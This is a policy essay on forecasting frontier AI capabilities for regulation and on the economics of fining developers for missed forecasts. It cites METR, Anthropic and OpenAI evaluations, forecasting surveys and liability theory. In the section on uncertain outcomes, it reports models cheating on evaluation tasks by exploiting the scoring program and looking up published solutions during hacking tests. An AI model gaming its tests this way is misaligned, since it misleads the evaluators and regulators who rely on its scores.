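A developer chooses its own fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, tools and limits on reasoning, so it can state them as assumptions in a forecast. For example, it could forecast a model's score with 50,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, a web browser and at most 32,000 tokens per answer. If it later decides to double the reinforcement learning, it can revise the forecast before the extra training starts. If it doesn't and the model beats the forecast, the size of the gain may still surprise the developer, but the miss would be at least partly due to its own choice.

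After a model is released, other people can add tools, scaffolding and repeated attempts, and sometimes fine-tune it, and many of them can afford to. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of the training cost would come to about $50,000, and at 0.01% to about $5,000. Caputo expected more companies to produce advanced models once progress depended less on huge pretraining runs, which would make it harder for regulators to know which companies to watch.

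How much control the developer keeps depends on how it releases the model. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can limit the number of attempts, refuse to offer fine-tuning and cut off anyone who misuses the model. It loses these options once it publishes the weights. Since publishing is the developer's decision, it should first forecast what skilled outsiders could do with the weights.

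Developers can also foresee some of the gains that outsiders make. Many come from methods that are already public, and a careful developer can try the best of these on its own model before release. Many others are improvements on earlier methods, so the record of past gains gives some idea of how large the next ones will be, even if nobody can say what form they will take. A developer in 2022 could have expected someone to connect its model to a search engine, though it couldn't have described the agents of 2023.

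The remaining forecast errors come from new methods, or from old ones that suddenly work much better on a new model. Developers cannot prevent these errors by forecasting more carefully, and the chance of one grows with time. Compliance would depend much less on luck if developers had to forecast only what a model can do with the methods known at release, for a fixed period such as six months, than under the open-ended duty in the early versions of SB 1047.

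## Past forecasts compared with measured outcomes

Most research on the accuracy of capability forecasts relies on backtests. A law would rely on forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome, and the public record of those is short. It consists mainly of developers' warnings about their next models and outsiders' predictions for the whole field. Forecasts for particular training runs are the rarest, though a legal duty that applied before training would require them.

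### Forecasts for a named run

The best-known public forecasts for a named frontier model are still OpenAI's two for GPT-4, which were both very close to the measured results. But OpenAI published the forecasts and results together in March 2023, and a company that waits for the results can choose not to publish a forecast that failed. These two successes are therefore weak evidence of how often developers' forecasts are accurate.

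In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that regulation based on capability tests rests on several assumptions, one of which is that forecasts are accurate. They think a good track record could justify some confidence in evaluators' forecasts, but they say no such record exists. They also warn that dangerous models may appear within a few generations, which would leave little time to build one. They quote Altman, who in 2023 called predicting an untrained model's capabilities "a fun guessing game".

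Even a conscientious developer would need years to show that its forecasts are reliable. If it trains one frontier model a year and gives a range that it claims has an 80% chance of containing the result, it will have only five results after five years. A developer whose ranges contain the result only 60% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of the five right.

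### Warnings about the next model

Anthropic's policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons, or when the company can't establish that the model is well short of that. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

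In one Anthropic trial, people spent 12 hours over two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Outside participants scored 24% on average with only the internet and 50% with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic staff scored 27% and 57%. Both groups therefore scored about 2.1 times as high with the model. Anthropic considered an increase of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of five times a significant extra risk. On a separate series of virology tasks, the model scored 69.7%. Anthropic would have ruled out the need for ASL-3 if the score were below 50% and taken a score above 80% as a sign that it was needed, so the result was inconclusive. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far enough from the ASL-3 threshold.

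Three months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them, and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. In a longer report on the decision, it wrote that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet it had decided to give its next, most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. The ASL-3 designation therefore can't confirm the warning.

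In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, dated 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices who want to create biological or chemical threats. The following month, it launched an agent that can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI described this as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

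Both warnings came before stronger safeguards, as warnings should. But a precautionary designation shows only that the company was unwilling to assume the model was below the threshold, not that the model had crossed it. Later proof that Claude Opus 4 was harmless would not make Anthropic's warning false, because Anthropic warned only of a substantial probability. OpenAI used firmer wording but named no model and gave no deadline, so a critic could never show that the time for its warning to come true had passed.

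### Statements about a model that already exists

Developers also make claims about what people will be able to do with models they have already trained. These claims resemble forecasts but are much easier to get right, because the developer can test the model first. Anthropic's conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one example, and OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, contains another. OpenAI rated its web research model "Medium" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, and found that it fell short of "High" even under the most generous way of counting its successes.

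On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, based on its own assessment. OpenAI was already using the model internally when it gave the warning, so the case shows that a developer can recognise a dangerous model before release, which is a different skill from predicting one before training.

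### Outside forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute has the longest series of expert forecasts with known results. In 2022 it gathered 169 people for a tournament on risks to humanity. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

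Participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the result that AI achieved on the MATH competition problems, and experts had given it 21.4%. The probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for the result on the MMLU exam questions, and 20.1% and 43.5% for the result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

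Four results in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than one, although they are not independent, since one unexpected improvement in language models could raise all four. The forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology. Over all 38 questions, individual participants also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

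In a later survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and others to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. However, a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

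This large miss is less clear than it looks because the test was small. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one, and together they had solved three. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems. If the 15 problems are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval around a score of five runs from about 15% to 58%, so the forecast is only just outside the range that chance might produce.

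People who follow AI closely have done better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores on five tests by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the sample was not typical. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for machine learning research problems and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of professional hacking competition tasks.

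Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench miss, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents made the avoidable mistake of not extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores to escape scrutiny. That error concerned what companies would disclose rather than what models could do, and a law requiring disclosure would remove it.

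### Outside forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Regulators care more about biological weapons than about mathematics, and here experts have been wrong in both directions.

In one study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory procedures. Most expected this after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities with internet access, compared with 43.8% for o3.

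That mistake also affected the panel's risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI already had, so the experts' own estimates implied a risk about five times as high as the one they gave. A regulator who asked them only for the overall risk would have received an answer that depended on a wrong date.

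The opposite happened with laboratory work. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with language models, a difference that was not statistically significant. These percentages are consistent with five people out of 76 and four out of 77.

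Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

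Models had become better than experts at answering written questions about laboratory problems, but this did not enable novices to do the laboratory work, at least not with the models of mid-2025. A forecast could therefore be right about test results and wrong about the danger, or the reverse. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern help to novices, which the laboratory trial measures more directly than any set of questions does. But such trials take months, so a developer is unlikely to have one for each new model.

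After seeing the results, the forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would expect 7% of novices with language models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had good reason to lower their forecasts after being 22 percentage points too high, but they may have overcorrected, because newer models could still produce the jump they had expected in 2025.

### Extending a trend by nine months

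A regulator could skip the experts and extend a trend. METR's time horizons are a convenient example because the organisation has reported a steady exponential trend in them. If T₀ is the horizon of a model today, d the number of days until the forecast date and D the doubling time in days, the forecast is

T = T₀ · 2^(d/D)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes at a 50% success rate. Anthropic released that model on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 273 days later. With METR's doubling time of 207 days, the time horizon would double 1.32 times over that period, so the forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 is 60 × 2^1.32, or about 150 minutes.

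METR measured 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes that reflects how few long tasks it has. The forecast was below that interval. METR later corrected an error that had raised the values of recent models by up to about a fifth. If the correction lowered this result by 20%, the estimate would be about 256 minutes, and if the interval shrank in proportion, it would start at 136 minutes and include the forecast. It would then be uncertain whether the forecast was wrong.

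The same calculation looks less accurate as a forecast of a date. Going from 60 minutes to 320 takes 2.4 doublings, or about 500 days at the old rate, so the predicted crossing would have been in July 2026. A developer that used the trend to estimate when it would reach a 320-minute threshold would have predicted a date seven and a half months too late.

The example is weak because it starts from a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is uncertain, and any error in it changes the forecast by the same proportion. A true value of 40 minutes would give a forecast of 100 minutes, and 90 minutes would give 225. A single model may also be above or below the trend for temporary reasons. A careful forecaster would fit a line through many models and give a range. The forecast also depends on the doubling time. The two measurements imply a doubling about every 113 days, but nobody could have calculated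 that in February 2025.

Experts seem to have relied on the older rate for too long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert predicted that the best time horizon at a stricter 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The best when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the forecast implied a doubling about every 216 days. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

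### The record in one table

The table keeps the kinds of forecast apart, because success at one is poor evidence of skill at another.

| Kind | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before a named run | OpenAI: GPT-4's loss on code and its pass rate on programming problems | Both very close, but OpenAI gave no figure for the error |
| Developer's next model | Anthropic, February 2025: substantial probability that it may need ASL-3 safeguards | May 2025: safeguards applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, crossing not established |
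| Developer's next model | OpenAI, June 2025: upcoming models will reach High in biology | July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High as a precaution, no definitive evidence |
| Existing model | OpenAI, August 2026: cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra | September 2026: OpenAI named it Critical |
| Whole field, made in 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
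| Whole field, for end of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine learning research): 1.1, where 1 is a human expert | 1.13 |
| Whole field, for end of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs): 88% | 80.9% |
| Whole field, for end of 2025 | Cybench (hacking tasks): 62% | 82% |
| Whole field, for end of 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks): 60% | 72.6% |
| Whole field, for end of 2025 | FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% |
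| Whole field, for 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard): 14% | At least 33% |
| Whole field | AI matches top virologists on written test: after 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Whole field | Novices with language models who complete laboratory tasks: 27% | 5.2% |
| Trend from one model | Time horizon in November 2025: 150 minutes | 320 minutes, before correction |

Six of these forecasts can be compared directly with a measured percentage. Four of the six were off by more than 10 percentage points. The forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low, and the forecast for the laboratory trial was too high. This record is a poor basis for fining people whose forecasts miss, but these forecasters did not have the developers' unpublished results, and the figures are medians of groups that included many casual guesses.

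We also can't tell from the record whether forecasts missed because of bad luck or bad forecasting. The experts who predicted virology scores might have been careless, or the jump in scores might have been unforeseeable with what people knew at the time. Only a comparison with the best method available then would help distinguish the two, and nobody has made one for most of the questions. In the 2022 tournament, where such a comparison exists, simple trend extension did as well as individual experts or better, so at least some of the experts' error was avoidable.

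The outcome of one forecast left out of the table is hard to interpret because it depended on a rating that OpenAI gives its own models. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. The organisers marked this as having happened, but OpenAI had made its July decision as a precaution. Respondents who said that models would not be that dangerous may therefore have been right, even though OpenAI raised the rating. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2, from the end of the year, did seem to meet the standard for a high rating.

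### When the measured outcome is uncertain too

For the newest models, the test result can be less certain than the forecast.

In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The three figures differ only in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. If a hypothetical model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. Its time horizon would therefore be shorter than those tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

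The highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than two and a half years of progress at a doubling every 207 days. By comparison, the nine-month trend forecast was off by a factor of about two. METR had also warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, which casts doubt on the two higher figures regardless of one's view on cheating.

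The software around a model can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's test of how well AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzle games. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which works the same way for every company's model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. A developer that had forecast 80%, with a tolerance of 10 points, would have missed by more than the tolerance in both cases, with a forecast about 17 points too high for the standard software and about 20 points too low for the software using OpenAI's features.

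Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing companies, and the higher one is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's features could get. The higher one is probably more relevant to a safety threshold, because a person planning harm would choose the better software.

Models with internet access can also look up the answers. When OpenAI tested its research model on professional hacking challenges, the model solved 29.6% of them per attempt. The figure fell to 17.7% when OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. On university-level challenges, it fell from 56.8% to 39%. With those attempts removed, browsing made no clear difference to the model's scores, so most of the apparent improvement from browsing had come from hints and solutions that other people had published.

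Sometimes the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-reviewed problems that involve repairing real software. The survey's forecast of 88% was seven points too high, and Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems were the reason, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They make up 16% of the whole set, so if no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which is below the forecast.

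The ceiling can't have been quite that low, because the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. Because the errors run in both directions, nobody can say with confidence what an accurate score at the end of 2025 would have been.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version of the test after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The survey's forecast for FrontierMath had been off by only 0.7 points, but that compares it with a result from the uncorrected problems.

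A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. OpenAI describes its safety tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better elicitation could reveal more capability. If a developer forecasts that a model will be able to do something dangerous and the tests find nothing, the forecast may be wrong or the testers may not have tried hard enough. But if the developer forecasts that the model will be safe, and a tester gets it to do the dangerous thing without using methods the forecast excluded, the forecast was wrong.

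### What a law must fix in advance

Each of the disputes over recent results turned on something that nobody had agreed beforehand. To make a miss provable, a law, or a regulator acting under one, would need to settle at least the following before training:

- which version of the model counts, including whether testers use one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests;
- the exact version of the test, and who runs it and when;
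- the surrounding software, the tools, the number of attempts and the computation allowed for each answer;
- how to score cheating and answers found online;
- how large the tolerance is, and how to treat statistical uncertainty in the result;
- what happens if the test turns out to be faulty or too easy.

Statistical uncertainty alone can decide a case. Suppose a developer had filed the trend forecast of 150 minutes, and the law allowed an error of up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, or 100 to 225 minutes. METR's central estimate of 320 minutes would be a clear miss. But its interval started at 170 minutes, which is within the tolerance, so the developer could reasonably argue that a miss had not been proved. Under a rule that counts a miss only when the whole interval is outside the tolerance, the forecast would pass.

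Such a rule is fair to developers, but it rewards imprecise tests. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the 95% interval is about 25 percentage points either way on a test with 15 questions, and about 4 on a test with 500. A developer free to choose the test would be safer with the short one. The regulator should choose the test, or at least set a minimum length, though for dangerous capabilities it may not have hundreds of good questions.

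Fixing the test in advance also has a drawback, because tests quickly become obsolete. By February 2025, Anthropic's models scored so well on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory skills, that the company no longer considered it a valid way to rule out danger. In the 2025 survey, a question about OpenAI's rating for persuasion was never resolved, because the company dropped the category from its framework in April. If a forecast is made before a long training run, its test could easily be obsolete by the time the run ends. The law would need to name someone who can replace a test and decide how existing forecasts apply to the new one, and that person should not be the developer.

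Barnett and Thiergart would also have developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and forecasts and have outside experts review them. That would help a regulator work out why a forecast failed, for instance because the training data changed or testers underestimated the smaller models. Their proposal would stop development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They believe that some of these, including the accuracy of forecasts, can't be justified at present, so it is hard to see how any frontier developer could continue under the proposal.

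Thresholds defined by danger are the hardest to set in advance. Anthropic keeps some of its weapons thresholds and results private because it considers them sensitive, though it shares its full assessment with outside testers. A regulator would need the same access, and a court might have to hear the evidence in private. The law would also have to specify whether a threshold counts as crossed when a developer treats its model as having crossed it only as a precaution. If it does, a developer that predicted its model would stay below the threshold could make its own forecast wrong by being cautious, which would give it a reason to be less cautious.

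## When a penalty for a miss punishes luck

Even if a law specifies every detail of a test in advance, a regulator who sees a miss can't tell whether the developer forecast badly or was unlucky. A simple model shows how bias and luck combine, and how much a fine can still improve behaviour.

### Bias and random error

Suppose the law asks developers to forecast a model's time horizon and counts errors in doublings, so a model that manages 8-hour tasks is one doubling above a forecast of 4 hours. The error is

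measured capability − forecast = b + ε

where b is a bias that the developer controls and ε is random error that it doesn't. The random error averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

In this example, half of all developers forecast honestly, so their bias b is 0. The other half shade their forecasts, perhaps to avoid extra safeguards, by filing one doubling below what they really expect, so their b is 1. A developer pays a fine if its model's capability exceeds the forecast by more than one doubling. An honest developer therefore pays when ε is above 1, and a shading developer pays when ε is above 0, which happens half the time however large σ is.

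| σ, in doublings | Honest developers who pay | Shading developers who pay | Honest share of those who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| 2 | 31% | 50% | 38% |

The last column understates the role of luck, because some developers who shaded their forecasts would have been fined anyway. With σ at 2, about 62% of the shading developers who pay would also have missed with an honest forecast. Together with the fines on honest developers, this means about 76% of all fines would have occurred even if nobody had shaded, compared with 9% when σ is 0.5. Luck can therefore account for most of the fines even when most of the developers who pay them shaded their forecasts.

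Nobody knows the real value of σ for frontier models. The nine-month trend forecast described earlier was off by about one doubling, and a single error of that size is compatible with either end of the table.

### The assumption that matters most

The model assumes that honest forecasts are right on average, everyone faces the same random error, shading is always one doubling, only underestimates count, and half of developers shade. Changing most of these assumptions has little effect on the 38% honest share. The share is 31% if developers shade by two doublings instead of one, 34% if the tolerance is two doublings, and 48% if misses in both directions are fined.

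The mix of honest developers and those who shade their forecasts matters far more. If 90% of developers are honest, they make up 85% of those fined when σ is 2 and 29% when σ is 0.5. If only 10% are honest, they make up 6% of those fined when σ is 2 and less than 1% when σ is 0.5. If half are honest, they can never be a majority of those fined, however noisy the forecasts are, as long as shading makes a fine more likely. To be a majority, they must make up more than 62% of the industry when σ is 2, or more than 96% when σ is 0.5.

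The fine is also supposed to change the mix. If it persuaded every developer to stop shading, everyone who paid would be honest. The same would be true if no developer had ever wanted to shade, so a regulator can't tell from the list of companies that paid whether the fine is working or pointless.

### From "mostly luck" to "unjustified"

The complaint also depends on the premise that a penalty is unjustified if it falls mostly on people who could not have avoided it. The economics of accident law gives a reason to doubt that premise.

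Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a court requires. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability mainly reserved for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Someone who is strictly liable chooses the amount of care x that minimises

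x + p(x)·h

where x is the cost of the care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. This is also the total cost to society, so the person chooses the best level of care.

Suppose a miss causes $20 million of harm, and a developer can improve its forecast by paying for small training runs. The chance of a miss is 40% if it spends nothing, 25% if it spends $2 million and 20% if it spends $5 million. The total expected cost, including the harm, is $8 million, $7 million or $9 million, so the developer spends $2 million. It still misses a quarter of the time, and each time it is fined even though it took the right amount of care. Without the fine, however, it would have had no financial reason to take any care.

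A fine therefore deters shading only to the extent that shading raises the chance of paying it. In the bias model with σ at 2, shading raises that chance from 31% to 50%, or 19 percentage points. If shading is worth $10 million to a developer, a fine of about $52 million cancels the gain. With σ at 0.5, shading adds 48 points, and a fine of $21 million is enough.

But noise makes deterrence expensive for honest developers, who can expect to pay about $16 million per forecast when σ is 2 and half a million when it is 0.5. In theory, the regulator could return this money. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) points out that a lump sum paid regardless of behaviour doesn't change incentives at the margin. If σ were 2 and every developer received $16 million for each forecast it filed, honest developers would break even on average and shading would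 still be unprofitable.

When a miss is mostly luck, a punishment that expresses blame is unjustified, because a careful developer hasn't done anything to deserve blame. A refund also can't undo a criminal conviction or restore a reputation. But luck doesn't by itself make a charge unjustified if the charge only requires developers to pay when they are wrong.

In the example, a negligence rule would lead to the same spending on care, because a developer that spends the required $2 million pays no fine. But *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) showed that people who are safe from liability once they take due care have no reason to limit how often they engage in a risky activity. Drivers who only have to drive carefully will take trips they barely value, although every extra trip endangers pedestrians. Similarly, a developer under negligence would go ahead with a training run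 worth $4 million to it, because it would pay only $2 million for care, although the total cost to society is $7 million. Under strict liability, it would cancel the run.

Fining developers for missed forecasts works only if the fine equals the harm, and a missed forecast often harms nobody. If a developer forecasts a time horizon of 4 hours and the model turns out to have one of 10 hours but is harmless, there may be no loss to measure. A miss matters when it leaves people without safeguards they needed, and the resulting harm varies enormously. If the fine is too high, developers will cancel useful training runs, particularly of unusual models whose capabilities are hard to forecast. Strict liability for damage that a model causes doesn't have this problem, because a court can measure the damage after it happens.

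### A miss as evidence of effort

Bengt Holmström won a Nobel Prize partly for working out when pay should depend on results that luck also affects. In the standard model, a result is the sum of effort and random error, and the employer sees only the result. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the person did. He argues that such a signal has value however noisy it is.

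How much pay should depend on a result is determined by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under high effort and under low effort. In the bias model, a shading developer is 22 times as likely to miss as an honest one when σ is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as likely when σ is 2. At the higher σ, a miss is therefore weak evidence of shading, and its size adds little, since even an error of three doublings is only 1.9 times as likely from a shading developer as from an honest one. A regulator should still take such a miss into account, but the evidence supports a light response.

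If the regulator already knows exactly how the developer made its forecast, it learns nothing more about the developer's effort from the miss. A miss is useful mainly when the regulator can't observe the work directly.

Comparing developers can also remove some of the luck. Suppose most of the random error comes from a new training technique that surprises the whole industry, and each company's own error has a standard deviation of only 0.5. Subtracting the other developers' average error would remove most of the shared surprise. Holmström describes such comparisons as a way to filter out external risk, though he warns that they can discourage cooperation or encourage collusion. AI also has few frontier developers to average over, and if they all shade their forecasts, subtracting the average would hide the shading.

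He also warns against strong incentives tied to a measure that people can manipulate. At the bank Wells Fargo, bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. A developer can influence both the forecast and the result, because developers often help run the test. If it owes $52 million when the score is too high, it has a strong reason not to look very hard for the model's best performance.

### Limits of the deterrence argument

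#### Defensive forecasts

The easiest way to avoid a fine for underestimating a model is to forecast too high. With σ at 2, a developer that raises its honest forecast by one doubling cuts its chance of paying from 31% to 16%. Raising it by three doublings, from 8 hours to 64, cuts the chance to 2% and saves about $15 million in expected fines. Unless the high forecast triggers expensive safeguards, the developer will probably file it, and the regulator will learn very little from it.

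Calfee and Craswell analysed the same kind of behaviour in companies that don't know exactly where a court will draw the line. Let x be how risky a company's conduct is, x* the best level for society, L(x) the expected harm to others and F(x) the chance of being held liable. If a liable company has to pay for all the harm, its incentive at x* is

[1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*) − F′(x*)·L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The first term is the temptation to take more risk because the company may escape paying. The second is the benefit of extra caution, which makes it less likely that the company has to pay at all. If the second is larger, the company is more cautious than society would want. This can happen even if courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Calfee and Craswell note that the same incentives arise when the legal standard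 concerns an outcome that depends only partly on what the company chose, which is the situation of a developer that pays for a miss.

Much of the problem comes from the sudden jump in the fine at the edge of the tolerance. In their model, if the penalty starts at zero there and rises in step with the harm, risk-neutral companies are never too cautious. In the forecasting example, a charge of $25 million for each doubling beyond the tolerance deters shading as well as the flat $52 million fine does, and it lowers the honest developer's expected payment from $16 million to $10 million. The saving from a forecast that is three doublings too high also falls, from $15 million to about $9 million, so developers still have a reason to exaggerate, but a weaker one.

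Fining overestimates as well would hardly deter shading when σ is 2. An honest developer would pay the fine 62% of the time and one that shades its forecast 66% of the time, so the fine would have to be about $240 million to cancel a $10 million gain from shading.

#### Risk aversion

These calculations assume that a company cares only about the average amount it pays. A start-up with $60 million in the bank would see a 31% chance of a $52 million fine very differently from a certain fine of $16 million. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to be too cautious, because companies will pay extra to reduce the chance of liability. Insurance can help, but Shavell finds that it tends to dilute the incentive to take care unless insurers can see how careful each company is and set premiums accordingly.

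Uncertainty can also harm companies that are neutral about risk. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of their research, Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov write that legal uncertainty harms companies when larger violations are more likely to bring enforcement. In the full paper, they explain that a company gains little by slightly adjusting its behaviour, while the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval directly lowers its profits. They think this helps explain why large corporations sometimes accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

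#### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $1 billion and its model could cause $10 billion of damage. A precaution costing $20 million would reduce the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the developer, so the developer won't take the precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell lists minimum asset requirements and safety regulation among possible responses. Noisy forecasts make the problem worse because they require a larger fine to achieve the same deterrence.

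*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But no developer could pay for the worst harms a model might cause, which favours rules that apply before harm occurs.

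### Penalising careless work or a knowing falsehood

A regulator could penalise careless forecasting instead of inaccurate forecasts. It would ask whether the developer trained enough small models, tried enough settings for them and allowed for later improvements. Random error in the outcome would then not affect the penalty, but the regulator could misjudge how careful the developer had been. Shavell notes that under negligence a court has to work out how much care was appropriate and observe how much the defendant took, while under strict liability it only has to observe the harm.

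The table uses the bias model with σ at 2 and equal numbers of honest and shading developers. It assumes that a review of the developer's work is wrong 10% of the time and that shading is worth $10 million.

| When the developer pays | Honest who pay | Shading who pay | Fine needed | Expected cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It underestimates by more than the tolerance | 31% | 50% | $52 million | $16 million |
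| It misses in either direction | 62% | 66% | $240 million | $148 million |
| A review finds the forecast unreasonable | 10% | 90% | $12.5 million | $1.3 million |
| It underestimates and a review then finds the forecast unreasonable | 3% | 45% | $24 million | $0.7 million |

The reviews deter shading much better than a simple fine for an underestimate because they are accurate. If they were wrong 40% of the time, they would deter it about as much as the fine. Reviewing only developers that miss protects honest developers best. It also saves work, since only about 40% of forecasts would need a review. However, a careless developer that avoids a miss by luck escapes review.

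Courts already look beyond an industry's habits when they judge whether conduct was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a cheap check on its forecast couldn't defend itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk can already serve as evidence of what is reasonable, and that good records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability.

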